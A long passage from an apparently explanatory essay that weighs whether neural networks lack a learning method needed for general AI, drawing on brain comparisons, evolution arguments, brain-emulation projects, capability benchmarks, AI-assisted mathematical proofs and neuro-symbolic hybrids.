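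Griffiths and colleagues argue that psychologists can no longer infer from people's behaviour that the mind works with symbols. The inference rested on people's ability to combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from few examples, and networks that nobody built out of symbols now do these things too. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote, for instance, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. On this view, logic and grammar describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve but not how it solves it, just as aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift but doesn't describe feathers and muscles.

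The two conclusions are compatible, and R. Thomas McCoy co-wrote both papers. Behaviour can't show whether a system uses symbols, so researchers have to look inside, where they have found something close to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn were partly right about that, and Newell and Simon could also claim some support for their view that anything with general intelligence will prove to be a symbol system. But neither result helps the case for writing symbols by hand, because training produced these without anyone specifying them. The results also rule out the simplest version of the missing-method explanation, that networks cannot represent variables at all, but leave open whether networks use variables reliably enough in long or unfamiliar problems.

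All these networks learned from data that symbol users had produced. Language models train on human writing, mathematics and computer code, and even Li and Webb's random words followed a rule that a person had chosen. Griffiths and colleagues think this training is critical to the behaviour. Children also grow up among people who talk, but they hear only about 10 million to 100 million words, while a language model trains on trillions of tokens. Networks trained on as much language as a child hears have so far been much less impressive. Llama can pick up the ABA pattern from two examples, but only after its training on trillions of tokens, whereas the babies in Marcus's experiment were seven months old and had heard far less language.

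## What comparison with the brain shows

The seven-month-olds who picked up the ABA pattern also used a network. A human brain, which nobody designed, has about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections (synapses) between them. It learns largely by changing the strength of those connections. General intelligence is therefore possible in some kind of physical network, so no barrier rules it out for all such networks.

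The brain shows that intelligence is possible, but not that today's artificial networks are the right kind to produce it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Moravec's comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. But birds didn't show whether a machine with flapping wings would carry a person, and the aircraft that succeeded had fixed wings and an engine. To learn more from the brain, we have to know which of its features matter for intelligence and whether artificial networks have them, or something that works as well.

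### The evolution argument

Moravec and Chalmers drew the stronger conclusion that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence before long, since evolution produced it despite being blind and slow. Shulman and Bostrom object that this argument assumes evolution had a reasonable chance of succeeding. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that it evolved on Earth is poor evidence of how likely it was to evolve.

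How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers. All of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this fact doesn't favour either easy or hard evolution. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories that imply many observers like you exist. This multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. That would rescue the argument, but it is a very strong conclusion to draw from almost no evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that the universe is infinite should be certain that it is.

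Because of the selection effect, someone who relies on self-sampling alone needs evidence that we weren't bound to find just because we exist. Octopuses and crows provide some. Our last common ancestor with octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses and crows separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. We could have existed without either animal, so their abilities are evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not very hard. This evidence doesn't show how hard it was to evolve nervous systems in the first place, or to get from the abilities of a crow to those of a person.

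The timing of evolution also gives evidence about how many hard steps intelligence required. Suppose there were n such steps, each of which would typically take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all, in order, by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Shulman and Bostrom put the habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, with some 1.1 billion still to come, so we appeared after about 80% of it. If intelligence evolves while a planet is habitable, the chance that it appears this early is about 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven hard steps, but about one in five billion for 100. Evolution therefore probably didn't need hundreds of hard steps. It may still have needed a few, and the formula doesn't limit how improbable each of them was.

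Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They assumed about 10²⁵ living neurons, most of them in insects, and a billion years of nervous systems. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, so simulating all of this in a year would take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second. Their full range, for cruder and more detailed simulations, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The best supercomputer of 2012 managed 10¹⁶, which is a good reason not to copy evolution literally. Engineers could skip a lot, such as the evolution of immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would save a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Evolution also works by trial and error, without the gradients that backpropagation supplies. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the computation needed to train a network.

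### How complicated is one neuron?

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much simpler a unit in an artificial network is than a real neuron. They took a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex, the outer part of the brain, and fed it random signals through more than a thousand synapses. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict this accurately. One type of receptor in the model makes the effect of an input depend on what is happening nearby on the same branch of the neuron. When the researchers removed this receptor, a single hidden layer was enough.

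The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the network's design, so this result doesn't show that a brain is equivalent to 86 billion deep networks, as people sometimes conclude. Beniaguev's network had millions of weights. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same neuron model using a unit with its own slowly fading memories and fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. A system can also be hard to imitate for reasons unrelated to its function. An exact simulation of a transistor takes many equations, though in a computer chip the transistor serves as a switch. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's complexity the brain uses for thinking.

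### Does the brain use backpropagation?

Backpropagation uses a network's later weights to correct its earlier ones. A computer program can look these up, but a synapse in the brain has no obvious way to receive the strengths of synapses further on, and it carries signals in only one direction. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, raised objections of this kind in 1989.

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that the requirement is less strict than it looks. They sent the error back through fixed random weights instead of the forward weights, and small networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually came to roughly match the random ones. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported that the method did badly on ImageNet. A year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues let the backward weights learn to match the forward ones, using only information available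 at each synapse, and nearly equalled backpropagation on ImageNet.

In 2020, Lillicrap, Hinton and three others reviewed whether the brain could learn by something like backpropagation. They proposed that feedback connections nudge neurons towards better activity, and that each synapse learns from the resulting change in activity. The brain would then approximate backpropagation without sending separate error signals. This shows that such learning could work in a brain, but there is little direct evidence that it happens there.

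Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that the brain does something different and better, which they call prospective configuration. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If one day it hears nothing because its ear is injured, it should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

In a toy version of the problem, the sight of the river drives one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell. All the weights are 1, so both predictions are 1, but the sound turns out to be 0. With a step size of 0.2, backpropagation lowers both the weight for the sound and the weight into the hidden unit to 0.8, because both contributed to the error. The prediction for the sound falls to 0.64, but the prediction for the smell also falls, to 0.8, even though the smell was present as usual.

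In prospective configuration, activity changes before the weights do. The hidden unit settles at ⅔, the value that best fits both what the bear saw and what followed. The weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time. The prediction for the sound falls to 0.85, while the one for the smell falls only to 0.97. For the same amount of useful learning, the method does about 30% as much damage.

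Song's networks learned faster than networks trained by backpropagation when data were limited or the task kept changing, and they reproduced some results of learning experiments on people and rats. But the networks were small, and letting the activity settle before every update is slow on ordinary chips, although a brain might do it quickly. This way of learning is a good candidate for a missing method, but nobody has shown that it would improve a large language model.

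### How much language does a child need?

Llama 3 70B, the model that solved the ABA patterns, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the number of words a child hears, even on a generous estimate. Such a large difference naturally raises the suspicion that the model's learning method is the wrong one.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much of the gap comes from inefficient training. Entrants may use only 10 million or 100 million words, much of it speech and children's books. The organisers run some tests of understanding and also test grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", where the model should assign the first a higher probability. In the first year, the winning models outscored models trained on trillions of words. The winners were transformers with modest design changes, trained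 by backpropagation. Attempts to imitate childhood more closely by starting with simple sentences mostly failed.

A network can therefore learn a great deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears. It can't gain the knowledge and reasoning that make large models useful from so little text, though a toddler doesn't have those either. The winning models could also go over the same text far more often than a child hears a sentence. In the 2024 contest, models that used more computing power generally scored higher, so part of their success came from using more computation to make up for having fewer words.

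Children also learn from more than words. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, that comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the training text of a large language model. Most of those bytes are redundant, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk well, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

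In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on what one child had seen and heard. They used 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore between the ages of six and 25 months, along with transcripts of the speech. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours. The result is encouraging for ordinary training methods, but matching common words to pictures is a small part of learning a language.

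Training a network by standard methods on everything a child sees, hears and touches would be a much better test. If the network learned to talk and reason like a child, that would largely refute the argument from data. If it failed while another learning rule succeeded on the same recordings, the missing-method explanation would be much stronger.

### Learning after training

People learn all their lives, but developers have good reason to freeze a language model's weights after training. When a network trains on something new, it tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting that researchers described in 1989. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) still list lifelong learning without such forgetting among the main open challenges for brain-inspired AI.

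Networks can also become worse at learning new tasks. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to distinguish two types of ImageNet picture, such as two kinds of animal. The network did not have to retain the old tasks. It reached 89% accuracy on early tasks but only 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Many of its units had stopped responding to any input, and others had become near copies of one another.

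Their remedy was to keep resetting a very small number of the least useful units to fresh random weights. Accuracy then stayed high over thousands of tasks. Other researchers have had good results with penalties that stop the weights from drifting too far from a healthy starting state. The success of such small changes is striking, because the problem looked like a basic defect of backpropagation. As with vanishing gradients, a modest technique may fix it. However, these experiments used networks much smaller than a language model, and resetting units does not protect old knowledge.

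A model with frozen weights can still use notes in its input, but that makes it more like a person with a notebook than a person who has practised. Notes would be enough for general AI only if they could capture everything worth learning on the job, and skills such as riding a bicycle suggest that they can't.

### What the genome provides

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair, because most of an animal's abilities are not learned. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. On this view, animals learn quickly because evolution has wired them to learn the right things, rather than because they have a better learning rule.

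Zador also calculated how much wiring the genome could specify. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times more than the genome holds. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as "connect cells of this type to nearby cells of that type", and learning must determine much of what those rules leave unspecified.

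A language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights holds nearly 200 times as many bits as the whole human genome, and most of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence. So babies can't inherit anything like a trained language model. They must inherit something compact, perhaps a good layout and learning rule with some built-in preferences. In 2024 Zador and colleagues showed that a similar limit on inherited information can work in artificial networks. They compressed the networks' initial wiring by orders of magnitude, and before further training the networks still performed nearly as well as fully trained ones on some simple tasks.

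A short recipe can still be hard to find, since there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of 1,000 bits. But Zador's calculation makes one version of the missing-method explanation more plausible, because it suggests that anything essential missing from current networks could be small enough for people to write down, unlike Cyc's millions of rules.

### Byrnes's case for a better learning algorithm

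Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the learning algorithm is the main thing missing. In a series of essays from 2022, he divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts out knowing nothing useful and learns everything within a lifetime. The other, mostly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate drives and reflexes and supplies the rewards that steer the learning. He accepts that evolution built a lot into the brain, but thinks most of it is in the second part.

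Byrnes's main evidence is the range of things that people learn. Evolution couldn't have prepared anyone for algebra or driving, yet much the same brain tissue handles both. People with brains like ours also invented farming, mathematics and computers with no earlier civilisation to imitate. He points out in a 2025 essay that language models were trained on text that already described all of this. If an algorithm needs a trillion words of human thought before it works, it can't be the one that produced those thoughts. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually discover the brain's algorithm and that it will need surprisingly little computing power.

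This is a serious argument, but it compares a language model with a civilisation. The inventions took billions of people and thousands of years, and a person who grew up without culture would invent very little. Byrnes can reply that those people still needed some method of inventing things, and that many copies of a language model, left alone for a long time, might not invent the same things.

Artificial networks also no longer learn only by imitation. AlphaZero learned Go without human games, reasoning models train partly by trial and reward, and AI systems have proved theorems that no one had proved before. But these domains are either narrow or ones where a computer can check success, while people built up fields such as law and history without any such check. A fairer test of Byrnes's claim would leave a whole subject, such as probability theory, out of a model's training text and see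 whether many copies working together could develop it.

His theory of the brain is uncertain too. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex's organisation is innate, and nobody has written down the algorithm he describes and shown that it works. Until somebody does, we can't compare it with backpropagation on the same data, as Karpathy and Gundlach did with older networks.

### Networks that predict brain activity

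Artificial networks and brains seem to have something in common. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed pictures to monkeys and to a network trained to recognise objects. Activity in the network's top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in the activity of a high-level visual area of the monkeys' brains, although nobody had trained the network to resemble a brain. Explainable variation excludes random differences between a monkey's responses to the same picture.

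Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did the same for language in 2021. They compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people who were reading or listening. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, and on one set of brain scans the best model accounted for almost all the explainable variation. A natural conclusion was that the brain, like the models, devotes much of its processing to predicting what comes next.

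The measure is weaker than it sounds. Researchers take the activity of the network's units, u₁, u₂ and so on, and find the weights that make a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … as close as possible to the recorded signal. They then test the formula on sentences they had set aside. GPT-2 XL, one of the best models, has 1,600 units in each layer, and the scans covered only 627 sentences. Such a flexible formula can pick up anything that happens to vary with the brain signal.

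Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 how this can go wrong. The sentences came from short passages, and brain signals drift slowly, so scans for neighbouring sentences look alike. Earlier studies had divided the sentences at random, which often put neighbours in both the training and test sets. A formula based only on which sentences were close together, with no information about language, then outperformed the language models. When Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage within a single set, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the models could predict.

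Even a sound prediction of brain activity doesn't show that a network works the same way as the brain. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 vision networks in 2024 and found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well, despite their very different designs. The networks' training images mattered more. Brains and networks probably end up with some of the same features because they deal with the same world. This is mildly encouraging for current methods, since it suggests that backpropagation finds representations as useful as the brain's, at least in perception. It isn't evidence about how either system learns, or about abilities the recordings don't cover.

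### How much computing power does the brain have?

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how much computing power would match the brain. The most direct one counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ operations a second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. (Moravec's estimate from the retina, 10¹⁴, is within this range.)

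Physics puts a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

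A single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use. At Carlsmith's central estimate, also 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times as many.

If this is right, it fits half of the prerequisites explanation very well, since neural networks became impressive at about the time that developers could afford a brain's worth of computation. It fits the other half less well, because GPT-4 used much more than that and still wasn't a general AI. Something other than raw computation must account for the difference. It could be the quality of the data, a set of modest techniques or, as Byrnes believes, a better algorithm. The calculation should also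 include evolution's work on the brain, and the Biological Anchors forecast of when general AI will arrive tries several ways of including it.

Memory and communication between chips limit brain simulation, as well as operations per second. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) calculate what it would take to simulate a mouse's 70 million neurons in real time. One modern chip could do the arithmetic, about 10¹⁴ operations a second. But the simulation needs one to two terabytes of memory, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 0.288, so storing it would take four to eight chips. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need at least 1,300 terabytes, and the chips would have to exchange signals constantly.

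### Attempts to copy a nervous system

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to reproduce what a system does, from an emulation, which must also work through the same internal causes. The obvious first candidate for emulation is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons (they count 300). Researchers published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986 after 15 years of work, but nobody has yet produced a complete emulation.

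BAAIWorm, from 2024, is one of the most advanced models. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail, connected to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it can wriggle towards food. Unlike real worms, it doesn't sleep, search for mates or learn which smells mean food.

The wiring diagram leaves out too much. It shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each connection acts, and 40% to 50% of the connections can differ from one worm to another. Neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that one would not have predicted from the wiring diagram.

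Another approach is to ignore the biology and train a network on recordings. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. In their best-scaling model, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. At that rate, predictions nine times as long would need recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Progress with fruit flies has been faster, even though their brains have about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the connectome of nearly the whole brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. All the neurons had the same simple properties. They used the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of the connection, and predicted from images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one number, a scale applied to every synapse, until sugar-sensing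 neurons had the right effect on a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming.

That is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number, and it supports Zador's view that the wiring contains a lot of an insect's abilities. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains why this result may not carry over to humans. Flies' brains are very similar to one another, and their wiring determines most of what they do, while learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex.

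In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The virtual fly used only a few, and the team partly chose their effects by hand. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies produced the walking. The visual system was connected but had little influence on behaviour, and the model largely lacked learning.

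Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how little such a video can prove. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes the work as a response to Eon's announcement. The researchers connected the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a network to translate the output of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the trained network. The researchers expect that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but they don't report trying one.

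Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped down to the synapses is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $100 in recent work on fish larvae, down from $16,500 for the worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which seems very unlikely. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human brain emulation a few decades away.

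### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

General AI only has to match what a brain can do, which doesn't require copying one. This answers Landgrebe and Smith's objection about simulating a brain. It also answers sceptics who sometimes treat the missing digital worm as a bad sign for general AI, arguing that if people can't reproduce 302 neurons in 40 years, there is little hope for 86 billion. The worm is hard to copy because researchers must measure how strongly each connection acts in a living animal, and their instruments can't yet record all the neurons at once. Training a network requires no such measurements. The digital sphinx is an extreme example of matching without copying, since it walks like a fly but has none of a fly's neurons.

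The failures do matter for arguments that rely on knowing how the brain works. Carlsmith's central estimate assumes that signals at synapses account for most of the brain's computation. If chemicals that spread between neurons are also essential to thought, the true figure could be higher, and evidence from the worm suggests that they are important in at least one animal. Claims about the brain's learning rule have even less support. A connectome records the connections in a dead brain at one moment, so it can't show how they changed during life. The fly models reproduce behaviour that a fly hardly has to learn, so even a perfect copy of those circuits wouldn't explain how a child learns to talk.

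## How systems in use perform: networks, hybrids and symbolic programs

Developers can find out what their own systems can do by testing them, without a theory of the brain. Trained networks, symbolic programs and mixtures of the two now attempt some of the same problems, so the comparative claim no longer depends only on history.

### How far trained networks have come

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to models. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In effect, the method fits a curve:

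p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is ½. If β is 1, the chance is 80% when t is a quarter of h.

The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

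The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on model usage inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests, and that the gap is growing.

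Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, have also risen fast. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published the test in January 2025. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026.

The results in mathematics are harder to attribute to practice on familiar questions, because nobody knew the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work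 with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so people disagree about how much of the idea came from the agents.

Other results needed less help from people. Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" says that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon proved, with very little human involvement, that eight smaller copies are always enough to cover a convex solid. (A cube needs all eight, because a smaller copy can't cover two of its corners.)

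### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, an error of only 38,262. The hypothesis implies that for any x above a few thousand, the error is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), or about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and accounts of their work are detailed enough to show what the mathematician, the network and the proof checker each contributed.

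Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about a simpler number system. The proof works by counting the zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones. If an equation has N solutions, and someone constructs a polynomial of degree d with a zero repeated m times at each solution, then mN can't exceed d, so N is at most d/m. For example, if d is 1,000 and m is 10, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians confirm that a zero is repeated by taking derivatives, but this doesn't work for ordinary whole numbers.

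The proof therefore replaces the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. The number of lifts is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to limit, so a sum of size one trillion would need about a million lifts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), which draws on the same four-page note by Alpöge, credits Claude with the chain itself. Alpöge wrote that he steered the work towards the right setting but that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The project took about six weeks.

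They also wrote the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from axioms, definitions and earlier steps, so Lean is as purely symbolic as MYCIN's inference engine. When a step fails, Lean's error message shows where, and a model can use the message to try again.

No person could have checked this proof by reading it. A draft in ordinary mathematical prose passed 250,000 pages, and the Lean version had 17.4 million lines. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the Lean version to 76,000 lines. These cuts were safe because Lean would have rejected any version with a gap. But Lean can't check whether the theorem at the end of the file is the Riemann hypothesis or an easier statement that resembles it. People have to read that statement and its definitions and make sure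 that nobody has added an assumption, which is far less work than reading the proof.

In this case, Claude and Alpöge came up with the ideas, and Lean confirmed that they were correct. Lean can sometimes also complete routine steps, such as arithmetic. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of more than a million lines of formal mathematics that volunteers wrote largely by hand. Mathlib is probably the nearest thing to a successful Cyc. Mathematics suits this approach because mathematicians can define their terms exactly, which nobody can do for the appearance of a cat.

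### What counts as a hybrid?

If a hybrid is any system that joins a network to explicit symbolic parts, Claude with Lean is one. Almost every AI product would also count, because ordinary programs run the network and handle its output.

Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, uses the word "hybrid" broadly and says that events have vindicated him. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the centre of its leaked source code he found a 3,167-line piece of classical programming with 486 branch points, in effect a huge set of if-then rules. He also counts Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as hybrids, along with any language model that runs code. He thinks Claude Code is better because it is a hybrid, not because of scaling.

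But if-then statements are not evidence of symbolic AI, since all large programs have them, including operating systems, Nielsen's example. It matters what the rules are about. XCON's rules specified where a circuit board should go, but nothing Marcus mentions suggests that the 486 branches contain knowledge of how to fix a user's program. If Claude Code can repair software its makers have never seen, its knowledge of how to do so presumably comes from the network.

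One can reply to Marcus that these systems also get their generality from the network. It learns to use a proof checker or a programming language much as a person learns to use a calculator, and the same network can use many different tools. Sutton told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". People wrote Lean, but it contains no advice about how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Sutton need not object to it.

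The two readings lead to different predictions, so we can test them by changing one part of a system at a time. If the symbolic part supplies most of the ability, removing it should greatly reduce performance on many kinds of task, and a weaker network with the same symbolic part should do nearly as well. If the network supplies the generality, a better network should greatly improve performance with the symbolic part unchanged, and later networks should increasingly perform well without it.

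Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran part of this test on AlphaGeometry in 2024. Its symbolic engine derives everything it can from the given facts, using hand-written rules of geometry. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests adding a point or a line, and the engine tries again. To prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, for example, it helps to add the midpoint of the base, which splits the triangle into two identical halves. These are the results on 30 olympiad problems:

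| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, with no engine | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written advice on what to add | 18 |
| Engine with the trained network | 25 |

This is a true hybrid, and Marcus is right to claim it. The engine alone did more than half of the work, and the network outperformed the hand-written advice. But the engine works only on geometry.

Later networks needed less help. In 2024 AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, and a second version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and one solution took three days. In 2025 language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language without a proof checker and within the students' time limit of four and a half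 hours. The problems differed between the two years, but the reply to Marcus predicts improvement in this direction.

Using a better network also makes a large difference. When Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate an English question into Cyc's formal language, the output looked right at first, but one line meant that the date was touching a blue object. By 2026 Claude could write millions of lines of Lean that passed the checker. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3, which didn't get error messages to learn from, but the main change was in the network, not in formal logic.

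Marcus could make a better argument from how networks are trained than from Claude Code. A trained network keeps what it learned from a tool even after the tool is taken away. AlphaProof learned by trial and reward, with Lean used to check which proofs earned a reward. Developers train reasoning models in a similar way on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in these same areas. So symbolic checkers may be essential during training even where networks no longer need them in use. To find out, somebody would have to train two identical networks, one with checkers and one without, and then test both without tools.

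Hybrids also need less training data when somebody knows beforehand what kind of reasoning a task requires. Scientific American describes a system by Jiayuan Mao in which a network recognises objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. A network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's hybrid reaches the same accuracy with a tenth as many examples, and 92% with a hundredth. The Tufts robot had a similar advantage because its builders knew that stacking blocks was a planning problem. General AI would have to recognise for itself which kind of problem it faced.

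### Three kinds of system on ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a puzzle in which grey lines divide the grid into black regions, each with a coloured square at its centre. The solver has to fill each region with pink if its central square is blue and orange if it is red. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement.

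The 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2, left out puzzles that a program could solve by trying every possibility, and its puzzles usually combined two or more rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps some puzzles private so that answers can't leak into training data.

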